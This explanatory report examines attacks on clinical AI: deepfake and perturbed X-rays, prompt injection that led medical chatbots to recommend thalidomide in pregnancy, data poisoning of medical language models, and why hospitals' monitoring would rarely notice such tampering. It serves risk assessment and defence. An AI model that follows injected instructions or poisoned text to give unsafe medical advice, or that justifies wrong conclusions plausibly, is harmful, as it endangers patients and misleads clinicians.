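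A few studies have tested radiologists without first warning them about tampering. In *CT-GAN* (2019), three radiologists diagnosed 80 lung CT scans without knowing that software had added or removed cancers in some of them. After the researchers explained the attack, the radiologists looked for tampering in 20 more scans.

A larger study with a similar design appeared in the journal *Radiology* in March 2026. Seventeen radiologists from six countries read 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from RSNA, which publishes the journal. ChatGPT generated some of the fakes, and RoentGen, an image generator from Stanford, made the others.

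In the first round, the radiologists rated the quality of 154 X-rays and diagnosed each one, without knowing that 77 were fake. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 (41%) said that some of the images were AI-generated. After the researchers told them about the fakes, the radiologists sorted real from synthetic X-rays with a mean accuracy of 75% on the ChatGPT set and 70% on the RoentGen set.

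The 41% is the share of radiologists who noticed that there were any fakes at all, while the 75% is the share of images they classified correctly, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. The figures therefore don't show that a warning raised accuracy from 41% to 75%, although The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* reports that accuracy "rose to 75 per cent".

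The unwarned figure matters more for detection, because a real attacker gives no warning. It probably also overstates how often a radiologist would notice an attack, since each participant saw 77 fakes and the researchers prompted them at the end. If every radiologist had the same independent chance of noticing each fake, that chance would be 1 − (10/17)^(1/77), or about 0.7%. This estimate is crude because some people are better at spotting fakes than others, oddities may stand out only when they repeat, and 17 people is a small sample. Still, an attacker who replaced a single X-ray would probably have a much higher than 59% chance of escaping notice.

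The fakes were also convincing as medical images. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports that the radiologists' diagnostic accuracy was about 92% on both real and fake X-rays. More experienced radiologists were no better at spotting the fakes.

The study tested four language models only on sorting real images from fake ones and did not include an attack on clinical AI. Its results therefore apply to an attacker who inserts a whole false X-ray into a patient's record, which could mislead a doctor with or without AI.

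### Small changes leave less to see

Synthetic X-rays often look too perfect, with overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and very symmetrical lungs, according to Mickael Tordjman, who led the *Radiology* study. An attack like the one in 2018 instead starts from a genuine X-ray and changes each pixel slightly. The patient's bones, lungs and any tumour remain as they were, so the radiologist has no strange anatomy to notice. A high score for spotting synthetic X-rays is therefore weak evidence that a radiologist would spot this kind of attack.

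However, the radiologist can still see the tumour. Zhou and colleagues argue that an expert may catch this type of attack easily because the software's answer does not match the image. This is a good argument about patient safety, provided that a radiologist actually reads the image, but a weaker one about detecting attacks. A radiologist who overrules the software has caught an error but has no particular reason to think that someone caused it.

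*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* describes an attack that used an image generator to redraw real chest X-rays so that a classifier would misread them. The attack required access to the classifier's internals. The researchers measured its effect by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.39 for a model that looked for a partly collapsed lung, and from 0.83 to 0.49 for a version that looked for many diseases.

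A clinician gave the same diagnosis before and after the attack for 95.9% of the single-disease images and 73.8% of the multi-disease ones. In the remaining quarter of the multi-disease images, the attack had changed what the clinician saw, so those cases are poor evidence that the model alone was at fault. The clinician assessed the diagnosis, not whether anyone had tampered with the image. The researchers say several radiologists should repeat the assessment.

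### Prompt injection and poisoned text

The most widely reported experiment on language models is the South Korean study that the OECD's monitor classified as an incident. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). They ran each of 12 scenarios three times per model with an injection and three times without, for a total of 216 conversations.

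In the attacked conversations, the researchers added hidden instructions to the patient's third message. For less extreme advice, such as taking red ginseng for diabetes, they used details of the patient's case to make it sound reasonable. For more dangerous advice, such as taking thalidomide during pregnancy, which causes severe birth defects, they cited invented studies and guidelines.

The models gave the unsafe advice in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations, a 94.4% success rate for the attack. They also gave it in 4 of the 108 conversations without an attack. Two turns later, the unsafe advice was still present in 75 of the attacked conversations. Claude 3 Haiku was the only model to resist any of the attacks, and it refused to recommend thalidomide all three times.

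The researchers then tried the thalidomide scenario on three larger models, with five attempts on each. This time they simulated malicious code in the patient's browser, such as a compromised extension, which adds instructions to a message before it reaches the model. The attack worked every time on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four times out of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These results suggest that a larger model is not a sufficient defence, but fifteen attempts on one scenario is a very small test, and the researchers note that later updates could change the result.

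No clinician reviewed the conversations, so the study can't show whether one would have stepped in. The researchers tested general-purpose models directly, without the checks that a company such as Doctronic says it adds around them, so a finished product could be harder to attack.

Reviewing transcripts later might not help much in detecting attacks, because the models also gave bad advice when nobody had attacked them. By the follow-up turn, they were giving inappropriate advice about opioids in 18 of 36 attacked conversations and in 10 of 36 unattacked ones. The advice in the unattacked conversations was only mildly inappropriate, but an auditor who found bad opioid advice in a transcript still could not conclude from that alone that someone had manipulated the model.

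Data poisoning is even harder to spot, because there may be no suspicious message to find when someone uses the model. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of text for training language models. As with bixonimania, an attacker would only need to get false text onto web pages that developers later collect. According to NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data (one part in 100,000) significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

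The poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on the public benchmarks that developers routinely use to evaluate medical language models, so a hospital that chose a model by its benchmark scores would have had no warning. This makes sense because a benchmark covers a wide range of medical knowledge, and the false text concerned only selected topics. *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs*, a trade-press summary of the study, calls for validation "beyond conventional benchmarking".

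Some topics may be easier to poison than others. Alber and colleagues' supplementary information shows that The Pile mentions depression, strokes and blood pressure often, while the names of specific drugs are among the rarest medical terms. There would presumably be fewer accurate statements about an uncommon drug to offset false ones.

### Models that write and summarise scan reports

Some newer systems write the radiology report themselves, which gives an attacker a more direct way to mislead a doctor. In *No Evidence of Disease*, Irshad, Kim and Kim (2026) used a public dataset to test attacks on two models that write reports on chest CT scans. They altered both the scan and the text prompt that accompanies it. The attack could make the models omit real nodules or lesions, or describe ones that did not exist. An omission could delay cancer treatment, and a false finding could lead to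 an unnecessary biopsy.

A false report of this kind may be harder to catch than a wrong score. If it leaves out a nodule, the rest can still read like a normal report. A doctor would have to open the scan to find the omission, but the doctor who ordered it may rely on the report alone.

Researchers have also tried to mislead commercial models whose internals they can't see. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) altered 100 chest X-rays and asked GPT-4.1, in the role of a radiologist, to classify them as normal, COVID-19, viral pneumonia or lung opacity. Some of the altered images led to serious misdiagnoses. *When Background Matters* (2026) gives examples of attacks that misdirected diagnoses by several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on images such as mammograms and ultrasound scans. These experiments are closer than the white-box ones to what an outside attacker would face, but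 they targeted general-purpose models, not authorised medical devices.

Other models rewrite a finished report in plain language for the patient. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) changed medical terms in 300 CT and MRI reports, or removed some of their conclusions, and compared the summaries that six models wrote from the original and altered reports. Among other things, it measured whether the summary reflected the change. This is a sensible test of accuracy, but a model that does well on it would also pass a malicious change on to the patient. Two radiologists assessed 105 cases to check the automated scoring, not to look for tampering.

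### Access, second readers and attempts

All of these success rates apply only once an attacker has gained access, because the researchers altered their own copies of the scans, messages or training text. An outsider's chance of success is the experimental success rate multiplied by the chance of gaining access, which none of the experiments measured.

Routine hospital image processing might also weaken an attack, although compression alone may not be enough. In the test on redrawn chest X-rays, JPEG compression raised one model's AUROC only from 0.44 to 0.46.

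The experiments provide even less evidence about how radiologists would respond to an AI's wrong answer. The Pittsburgh radiologists judged whether images were real and did not see the model's answer, while those in the *Radiology* study made diagnoses without AI advice. In a clinic, a radiologist might catch a tumour that the software had missed, or might look less carefully because the software had reported a clear scan. To find out, researchers would have to give radiologists altered scans with the AI's false answers and ask only for a diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues list the effect of altered images on radiologists' diagnoses as a question for future work.

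Experiments cannot show how often people attempt attacks in practice, because the researchers decide how many attacks to run. Finlayson and colleagues argue that fraud gives people a reason to try, but their experiment does not test this.

A vigilant radiologist would also be less useful if attacks were rare. Half the images were fake in both the Pittsburgh test and the *Radiology* study, but in a hospital the share would be far smaller. The best Pittsburgh radiologist caught 71% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 6% of the real images. If one mammogram in 10,000 were fake, that radiologist would raise about 850 false alarms for every fake caught.

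## Would anyone have reason to attack clinical AI?

Many people could profit from a wrong output, but most of them can get the same result more easily without attacking the AI. That is a good reason to expect few attacks on scans. It is a much weaker reason to expect few attacks that use billing codes or ordinary language, because health care fraudsters already falsify both.

### Easier ways to steal

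When Finlayson and his co-authors warned in 2019 that fraudsters might attack medical AI, Matthew Lungren of Stanford's Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Imaging found the idea a bit far-fetched. "There are a lot of easier ways to defraud the system, frankly," he says in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019).

Fraud prosecutions support him. Scott Charmoli, a dentist in Wisconsin, broke his patients' teeth with a drill, X-rayed the damage and sent the images to insurers to show that the patients needed crowns. He billed more than $4.2 million for crowns between 2016 and 2019, according to the Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Finds Grafton Dentist Guilty of Healthcare Fraud and False Statements* (2022). Dentistry Today notes that he did not alter any digital X-rays, so software that read them would have correctly reported broken teeth.

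An Ohio cardiologist falsified his readings of patients' images. According to the Department of Justice, he recorded false blockages and put stents in arteries that were less than 70% blocked. He did not need to alter the images because he was the one who reported what they showed. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a New York cardiologist falsified patients' symptoms to get insurers to authorise tests and procedures in advance.

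These cases show that simple methods work, but they don't rule out the use of more sophisticated ones, because all three men were caught and someone who altered images skilfully might not be.

Outside criminals have a different reason to leave the AI alone. Ransomware makes money because the hospital knows at once what it has lost, whereas nobody pays to stop secret changes to scans that they don't know about. Altering scans also takes more work, because the gang needs the model or a good substitute as well as the images, and a radiologist might still report the tumour that the software missed. A gang could reveal the corruption and demand payment, as in Renato Cuocolo's scenario, but then the attack would no longer be secret.

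### How real attackers get past machine learning

Finlayson's 2018 experimental attack relied on gradients, which show how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that criminals rarely bother with such calculations and mostly use simple tactics.

Their best evidence comes from a security company's detector for phishing sites, which are fake web pages that steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, so human experts were needed to sort them. In a 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues said the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. They looked closely at a few of the others and found tricks that attackers had known for decades.

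This is better evidence than an empty database because the researchers examined what attackers had sent. However, they examined only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. A good gradient attack makes a model confidently wrong, so a page built that way would probably have passed as harmless and never entered the sample. The researchers also found no gradient attacks in the AI Incident Database, but that database can miss attacks in any field. Their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for software that detects network break-ins, but it cites the earlier work and reports no new search.

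The economic part of the argument is stronger. Apruzzese and colleagues expect an attacker to choose the working method that takes the fewest resources, and using knowledge of the field often takes fewer than using mathematics. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. In health care, billing staff have comparable knowledge because they learn which claims an insurer rejects.

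Access is a further obstacle. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI, 15.5% of them at health-care companies. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders had the access needed for a white-box attack, while 34.6% reported that outsiders had the access needed for a black-box attack. But the black-box attacks in research papers most often needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and few systems allowed a number in that range. About 16% of respondents allowed fewer than 100, and a similar share set no limit. The survey covered only the access companies grant, not what an intruder could take.

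Even an attacker with access may succeed less often against a real service than published rates suggest. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested black-box attacks on commercial cloud services and found them less effective than research papers had claimed, partly because of common mistakes in how researchers measured success.

### The contest over billing codes

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) agree that most manipulation in health care is simple. They argue in *Science* that doctors and insurers are already in a contest over what a payment system will accept, and that the contest could become more technical as insurers automate it.

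In the United States, doctors describe each visit in standard codes, which insurers use to decide whether to pay. Some doctors "upcode", or bill for a more expensive service than they provided. Others stay within the rules but choose accurate codes that insurers are more likely to pay for. The Endocrine Society, for example, advised doctors treating obese patients to list specific conditions, such as high blood pressure, instead of using the code for metabolic syndrome, because insurers tend to reject that code alongside obesity.

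Insurers increasingly use machine learning to catch dishonest claims, and Finlayson and colleagues describe how fraudsters might respond. For example, an insurer might pay to remove a mole only if a melanoma classifier labels it malignant. A dishonest dermatologist might first submit photographs of another patient's mole. The insurer could then check that each photograph shows the right patient, since medical images are often as distinctive as fingerprints. In response, the dermatologist could alter the pixels of the right patient's photograph, changing the classifier's output while keeping the patient identifiable.

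This is plausible, but Charmoli's case suggests that it overlooks another option. A fraudster whose insurer insists on a genuine image of the right patient can physically alter the patient before taking the image. This requires no model, though it is often cruel and sometimes impossible.

Insurers have a weaker reason to attack. Finlayson and colleagues suggested in 2018 that an insurer could add noise to photographs of mildly diseased eyes so that fewer patients would qualify for surgery. But an insurer that runs its own software could raise the threshold for approval instead. It would need to attack only if someone else controlled the model and the insurer had to accept its result.

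### A claim just below the threshold

Treatment for faulty leg veins shows how a fraudster might choose between these methods. Ablation closes a vein in which blood flows the wrong way, and patients qualify for it partly on measurements. In 2026, a cardiology group agreed to pay $4.75 million to settle allegations that it performed unnecessary ablations, according to the Department of Justice's *Arizona Cardiology Group to Pay $4.75M to Resolve Allegations* (2026). Legal Reader reports that investigators said details about vein size, the length of abnormal blood flow, symptoms and earlier treatment were inaccurate. The settlement did not establish liability.

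In a hypothetical example, an insurer's software reads the ultrasound scan, the diagnosis codes and the doctor's note, then scores the claim out of 100. It automatically pays $2,000 for any claim that scores at least 70, and one patient's claim would score 66. The doctor would gain the same $2,000 by changing any of the three inputs enough to reach 70, so his choice of input depends on the cost and risk of changing each one.

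| Input | Cost of changing it | What could expose the change | Possible excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan (altered pixels) | A copy or imitation of the insurer's model, and the skill to attack it | The original image on the ultrasound machine | Almost none |
| Diagnosis code | Seconds | An audit of the patient's notes | A coding mistake |
| Wording of the note | A minute or two | The patient, if an investigator asks | A difference of clinical opinion |

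The doctor would do best to change the wording. If he paid a programmer $20,000 to build an attack on the scan, he would need ten extra claims to recover the money, while a false sentence about failed treatment would earn him $2,000 the first time. Testing the attack on the insurer's software would also be risky, because every query is a claim that an investigator might read.

One advantage of altering a scan is that, in a borderline case, even an expert who reviews the image may be unable to say that the software got it wrong. But the alteration would not hide an unusual number of procedures. Charmoli was in or above the 95th percentile of Wisconsin dentists for crowns in each year from 2016 to 2019, according to one insurer's data. A vein clinic that suddenly qualified twice as many patients would also stand out, whichever input it had changed.

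A clinic can also produce a misleading scan without a programmer. A former sonographer at a vein centre alleged that its staff used "improper techniques" to perform and analyse ultrasounds, then billed for treatment based on the false findings. The surgeon and his companies paid $3.7 million to settle the case, according to Becker's ASC. This method is inexpensive, but it relies on colleagues not reporting it, as the sonographer did here.

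A doctor might not have to lie to change a clinical AI's output. Finlayson and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a program scores patients for their risk of opioid abuse. Changing "back pain" to "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" to "alcohol dependence" moves the score from high to low, and an investigator would find nothing clearly false in the note.

Anyone who falsifies a note to get it past approval software has carried out an adversarial attack, because payment software counts as clinical AI. A prosecutor would call it fraud and would have little reason to establish whether a person or a program approved the claim. Some of these attacks may therefore already be in court records as ordinary billing fraud, which could help explain why so few are documented.

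*The Ontological Attack Surface* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, also argues that coded data is the more practical target in administrative systems. In its simulation of 1,000 synthetic patients, total error was 0.31 without an attack, 0.39 after a single large distortion, and 2.94 after a small distortion that built up gradually. If real systems behave the same way, an attacker would do better with many small false entries, which an auditor is also most likely to mistake for carelessness.

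### Motives other than insurance fraud

**Obtaining drugs.** Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who is sure her patient needs oxycodone and types specially chosen phrases into the record so that the insurer's software approves it. The New York cardiologist is a partial precedent, because he falsified symptoms to get approvals, though for tests and procedures rather than drugs. A doctor who believes she is helping her patient may feel less guilty than a fraudster would, which could make this kind of manipulation more common.

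**Trial results.** Scott Reuben, an American anaesthetist, went to prison in 2010 after fabricating data in studies of painkillers. If a trial used AI to measure tumours, a drug company could alter the scans taken after treatment so that the software measured smaller ones. The 2018 paper cites an estimate that a cancer drug's median revenue reaches $1.67 billion within four years of approval. Building an attack would cost very little by comparison, and the company may already hold the images. The argument that attackers have cheaper alternatives is therefore weak here, if a regulator relies on the software's measurement. In 2019, regulators had only expressed interest in doing so.

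**Sabotage.** Attackers have repeatedly disrupted hospitals. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware forced the NHS to cancel thousands of appointments. Shutting systems down causes disruption faster than making their outputs slightly wrong.

**Commercial promotion** has the clearest precedent of any motive after billing fraud, in the Practice Fusion alerts and the instructions that Microsoft found in AI assistants' memory. A promoter doesn't need to reach any particular patient, because a small shift in advice across many consultations is enough. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* lists drug companies and health-care providers among those who might exploit the attacks it tested. It also found that the manipulated models could give plausible reasons for wrong conclusions, which would help a promoter.

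**Targeted harm.** Health workers have murdered patients, but by simpler means. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, used injections of diamorphine. Finlayson dismissed the idea of a doctor manipulating a cancer diagnosis to kill someone, telling Axios, "There's way more effective ways to kill a person." A missed tumour kills slowly, if at all, and another doctor may find it first. An attacker might still choose this method because it would look like an ordinary error, but nobody has documented such a case.

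### What has changed since Lungren's remark

Lungren was answering a warning about carefully calculated changes to images. Prompt injection needs only a sentence, so manipulating a model that reads text from outsiders is now almost as easy as defrauding a person.

The mathematical work behind an attack has also become cheaper. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave AI agents a clinical prediction model, patient data and written instructions for testing the model's security. The agents had to write all the code themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each succeeded in all 18 runs, at a total cost of $12 and $8 respectively. An older model, GPT-4o, succeeded in 11 of 18.

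At less than a dollar a run, the agents would save the imaginary doctor most of his $20,000 bill, but their test was easier than his task. Only two of its four parts were evasion attacks, the models worked on tables of numbers instead of images, and the agents had access to the models from the start. Agents that can write the code still need a model to run it on, so access now accounts for more of the cost than skill does.

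Image forgery has also become easier. The British insurer Aviva has reported more claims supported by AI-generated images, particularly for cars, according to eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims Aviva Fraud Hits £233M*. Admiral, another insurer, links a sharp rise in cases during 2025 to manipulated images and other fabricated material, according to Digital Trends' *AI images are now being abused to fake evidence*. These reports suggest that fraudsters are willing to use forged images. But a fraudster who can generate a convincing picture of a dented car, or perhaps of a diseased lung, has even less need to calculate invisible changes to a real one.

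Human review is also shrinking in some places, as in the later phases of Utah's prescription pilot. Without review, a manipulated output can lead directly to a prescription or a payment, which makes the manipulation more rewarding. This matters more when the attacker is a patient or an outsider, because review was never much protection against fraud by clinicians, who would be checking the outputs they had manipulated.

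### Which attacks are probably rare

Low motivation best explains why there are few documented cases of one kind of attack, invisible changes to hospital scans. These attacks require access that few outsiders have, they earn nothing directly, and doctors who want to cheat have easier methods. It would not be surprising if people had attempted very few of them by late 2026. Drug trials are the main exception, because the possible gain is so large.

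Data poisoning would suit some attackers better than others. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 71.6% of respondents said that outsiders could not access their training data, and a criminal who wants money soon has little use for an error that may appear years later. But fewer than half of the respondents with closed data said they used no public sources, and 48.1% of all respondents adapted models that someone else had built. A company that wants to promote a product could therefore place text on public websites at little cost, and it can wait for the effect.

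The explanation is weakest for prompt injection and for manipulated codes and notes. Prompt injection needs little skill, and companies have already used it on general-purpose assistants to promote themselves. The lack of a confirmed case in a clinical product could still mean that few people have tried, since many of these products are new and an attacker has to know that one is in use. People certainly falsify codes and notes for money, but nobody has counted how often software, rather than a person, accepted the result.

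## Would a hospital notice an attack on its AI?

Some attacks on clinical AI are probably rare because few people have a motive. But a hospital would be unlikely to notice an attack that harmed only a few patients. Tampering leaves traces mostly in files and logs that nobody reads without a reason, and the errors it causes look much like the mistakes clinical AI makes anyway.

### What an attack leaves behind

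Suppose an intruder wants a hospital's software to miss a lung tumour on a chest X-ray. The X-ray machine sends the image to the hospital's archive, and transfer software copies it to the AI system, which scores it. A radiologist writes a report, and the doctor who ordered the X-ray acts on it. If nobody sees the tumour, the patient may return a year later with symptoms, and a biopsy will show cancer.

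The evidence left behind depends on where the intruder altered the image. If the intruder altered the copy on its way to the AI, as in the claimed NHS attack, comparing it with the archived original would reveal the change, but the AI system may not keep its copy after producing a score. If the intruder altered the archived image itself, the hospital may have no clean version to compare it with.

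The transfer software would normally log which account sent each file and when. But an intruder who has stolen the right account leaves entries that look routine, so the log helps mainly when someone already suspects tampering on a particular day or with a particular patient's files.

Records are more scattered when a system combines equipment from several companies. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, give the example of a system that recommends insulin doses. A glucose meter sends readings to a phone, which passes them to a model in the cloud that returns a dose. Patients or clinics often connect the parts themselves after buying them. If someone altered a reading between the meter and the phone, the meter might still hold the true value, but the company running the model would have only the false one. The false value might not look odd, because blood sugar varies a lot from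 patient to patient.

Evasion leaves the model unchanged, so the only trace is a low score for an image that shows a tumour. Data poisoning changes the model, but often before the hospital receives it. Since October 2024, British regulations have required providers to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026). The inventory lists the current version and the year the hospital installed it. This might help show that a run of missed tumours began after an update, although the timing would be imprecise with only the year recorded. It would not show that someone had corrupted the data used to train the updated model.

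An attack could also show up as a conflict with the radiologist's report. A radiologist who sees a tumour will report it even if the software missed it, and the hospital then has a record of the disagreement. In a survey of radiologists described by Antonopoulos, only one in five AI results was available before the radiologist reported. A result that arrives later cannot mislead that radiologist, and it gives the hospital two independent readings of the same image. But someone has to compare the two afterwards to notice a disagreement.

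The later diagnosis is the clearest sign that something went wrong, but it comes long after the attack, and the doctor who finds the tumour will be busy treating it. To connect it to the attack, someone would have to find the old X-ray, see that the tumour was already visible, and look up the software's answer. Even then, it would look like an ordinary miss. A very different score from running the archived original through the same version of the model would be good evidence that the image was changed in transit. Few people would try this unless they already suspected tampering.

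Prompt injection may leave better evidence. A referral letter containing a hidden instruction usually stays in the patient's record, so an investigator could find the instruction years later. Poisoning by a supplier perhaps leaves the worst evidence, because the corrupted data is outside the hospital and contracts may prevent the hospital from examining the model.

### Why the errors look ordinary

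A hospital that noticed more errors than usual would have many innocent explanations, such as drift or a software update. The Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to discuss any change in performance with the vendor, who may recalibrate, retrain or upgrade the model. This advice is sensible for drift, but following it after an attack could destroy evidence, because an upgrade might replace the model that an investigator would want to examine.

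Accuracy also fluctuates in normal use. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 model whose AUROC varied between 0.66 and 0.74 over 19 weeks. An attacker could do a lot of harm within that range. AUROC measures how well a model ranks diseased images above healthy ones. In a set with 200 diseased images, each counts for 1/200 of the AUROC, so an attacker who hid five of them by pushing their scores to the very bottom would lower it by at most 0.025, about a third of the COVID-19 model's range.

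An attacker could also make the change gradually. *Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, reports a simulation in which a 1% distortion of administrative data built up over 100 cycles, with the system's outputs becoming its inputs, and led to far more error than a single 10% distortion. The researchers call the effect of the 10% distortion "operationally indistinguishable from noise". A hospital that compared each month only with the month before might see almost nothing at any point, whereas a comparison with the first month would eventually show a large change.

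### Five extra missed cases

A hypothetical hospital shows how much of an attack chance alone can hide. Its software reads 10,000 scans a year, of which 200 show disease, and it normally misses 10% of those, or 20 cases. If the software has the same independent chance *p* of missing each of *n* diseased scans, the standard deviation of the yearly total is

√(*np*(1 − *p*)) = √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 4.2

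An attacker who hides five more cases raises the year's misses from 20 to 25, about 1.2 standard deviations above normal. Even without an attack, the hospital would have 25 or more misses about one year in seven, so it would have little reason to suspect one.

Combining figures from many hospitals can help, depending on how many of them the attacker has reached.

| Hospitals counted | Expected misses | Standard deviation | Extra misses | Excess, in standard deviations |
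|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, attacked | 20 | 4.2 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 40, all attacked | 800 | 26.8 | 200 | 7.5 |
| 40, only one attacked | 800 | 26.8 | 5 | 0.2 |

If all 40 hospitals are attacked, the extra misses in their pooled figures grow in proportion to the number of hospitals, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. The excess becomes far too large to be chance. If only one hospital is attacked, the extra misses are even harder to detect in the pooled figures than in that hospital's own.

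An excess of 7.5 standard deviations would still not prove an attack, because a faulty update that raised the miss rate from 10% to 12.5% everywhere would also produce 200 extra misses. The supplier would presumably look for a fault first, which would usually be the right decision.

A single hospital could wait for more data. If the attacker hid five cases every year, the total excess would pass three standard deviations, a common alarm threshold, in the seventh year. But this works only if the normal miss rate stays at 10% throughout, and few hospitals keep the same scanners, software and patients for seven years.

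An attack concentrated on one group of patients is easier to detect. If all five hidden cases came from a group with only 20 diseased patients, the software would miss seven of them instead of the usual two, an excess of about 3.7 standard deviations. But the hospital would have to count that group's missed cases separately to see this, and if it counts enough groups, some will look unusual by chance.

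### Waiting for the correct answer

These calculations assume that the hospital knows which 200 scans showed disease, but it often doesn't, at least not for a long time. If the software flags a tumour, the doctor orders more tests, and a biopsy may show within weeks whether the software was right. But nobody takes a biopsy of a lung that looks healthy on the scan. Missed cases therefore tend to come to light much later than false alarms, which helps an attacker who wants to hide disease.

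Some missed cases never come to light. The patient may move away or die of something else, and if a tumour turns up two years later, it may be hard to tell whether it was visible on the first scan. If the hospital learned the truth about only half of its 200 diseased patients, it would expect to find 10 misses without an attack, with a standard deviation of 3. The attack would add 2.5 on average, so the excess would shrink from 1.2 standard deviations to about 0.8.

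Hospitals can check an AI's output against a quicker substitute for ground truth. The Royal College of Radiologists says a pathology result or the patient's final outcome is ideal, but it accepts the radiologist's report or a follow-up scan. The American College of Radiology's monitoring service, Assess-AI, compares AI output with labels taken from radiology reports, according to the imaging trade site The ICE Community.

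Auditing the AI against radiologists' reports is practical because almost every scan has a report and few have a biopsy. It works well if the radiologist reads the scan without relying on the AI. But if the radiologist trusts a false all-clear, the report repeats the mistake and the audit counts the AI as correct. The audit therefore becomes less able to detect the AI's errors as radiologists rely on it more.

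Some clinical AI errors show up quickly. If an AI system recommends too much insulin, the patient who takes it will have low blood sugar within hours, and the meter will show it. But the patient would probably blame a missed meal or a long walk. Quick feedback makes a bad outcome easier to notice but does much less to show that someone caused it.

### What hospitals check

The best figures on monitoring come from a federally funded survey of US hospitals that the American Hospital Association carried out in 2024. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results. The survey covered predictive AI, meaning models that classify patients or give them a risk score. The table shows how many of the hospitals using such models said they checked them.

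| Check | At least some models | All or most models | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after the model went into use | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The last row matters most for detecting attacks, because a model that was accurate when the hospital installed it can still be attacked later. Hardly any respondents said their hospital did no monitoring, but nearly a fifth did not know, although the survey was meant for whoever knew most about the hospital's IT. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* gives 58.1% as the share of hospitals that monitored any of their models, but this appears to be a misreading of the share that monitored all or most of them.

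Using the same survey, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* that a slightly lower share of hospitals, 53.3%, monitored most or all of their models, perhaps because the paper covered a wider group of hospitals. They also found that 32.6% of hospitals with predictive models did none of the three checks on most of their models.

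Hospitals' monitoring may be weaker than these figures suggest. The hospitals reported on their own work, and only 51% of those surveyed responded. "Monitoring" could mean a monthly comparison with patients' outcomes or a yearly look at how often an alert fired. The survey also focused on models connected to electronic patient records, so its results may not apply to software that reads scans.

Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to check their models. They were also less likely to have any. Only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI built into their patient records, compared with 86% of hospitals in a larger group. An attacker would therefore find fewer targets among them, but would be less likely to be caught.

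The survey also asked who was responsible for evaluating the models. Two-thirds of hospitals named a dedicated committee and 60% named heads of department, but only 41% named IT staff, the lowest share of any group listed. A hospital where clinicians and IT staff work separately could notice a problem without recognising an attack, because clinicians are better placed to spot a wrong answer and IT staff to spot a tampered file.

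Generative AI is harder to assess because the survey's questions about checks covered only predictive AI, so there are no matching figures for the systems most exposed to prompt injection. In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals used a language model connected to their patient records and another 24.7% planned to within a year, according to Everson and colleagues. Among hospitals that did none of the three checks on most of their predictive models, 28.2% already used such a language model. The American Hospital Association (2026) is asking about AI again in this year's survey, but searches found no results newer than those for 2024.

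In England, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) studied a programme to introduce chest AI at 66 NHS trusts. They interviewed 51 people and found overstretched clinical staff, limited knowledge of AI, and large differences between sites in oversight, IT systems and data quality. The study covered buying and installing the software, not monitoring it, but the same overstretched staff would presumably have to do much of that too.

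### Two failures without an attacker

Epic, a large US supplier of patient-record systems, developed a model to warn staff when a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many hospitals were already using it by 2021, when outside researchers published a test of it on patients at their own hospital. Its AUROC was 0.63, far below the performance Epic had advertised, according to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*.

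This failure should have been easier to find than an attack. Nobody was trying to hide it, and sepsis usually becomes clear within days, so hospitals' own records contained most of the outcomes needed to check the model. The shortfall was also much larger than the 0.025 that five hidden cases could cause. Some hospitals may have tested the model earlier and not shared the results, but the main problem seems to have been that too few people measured its performance, although doing so was quite feasible.

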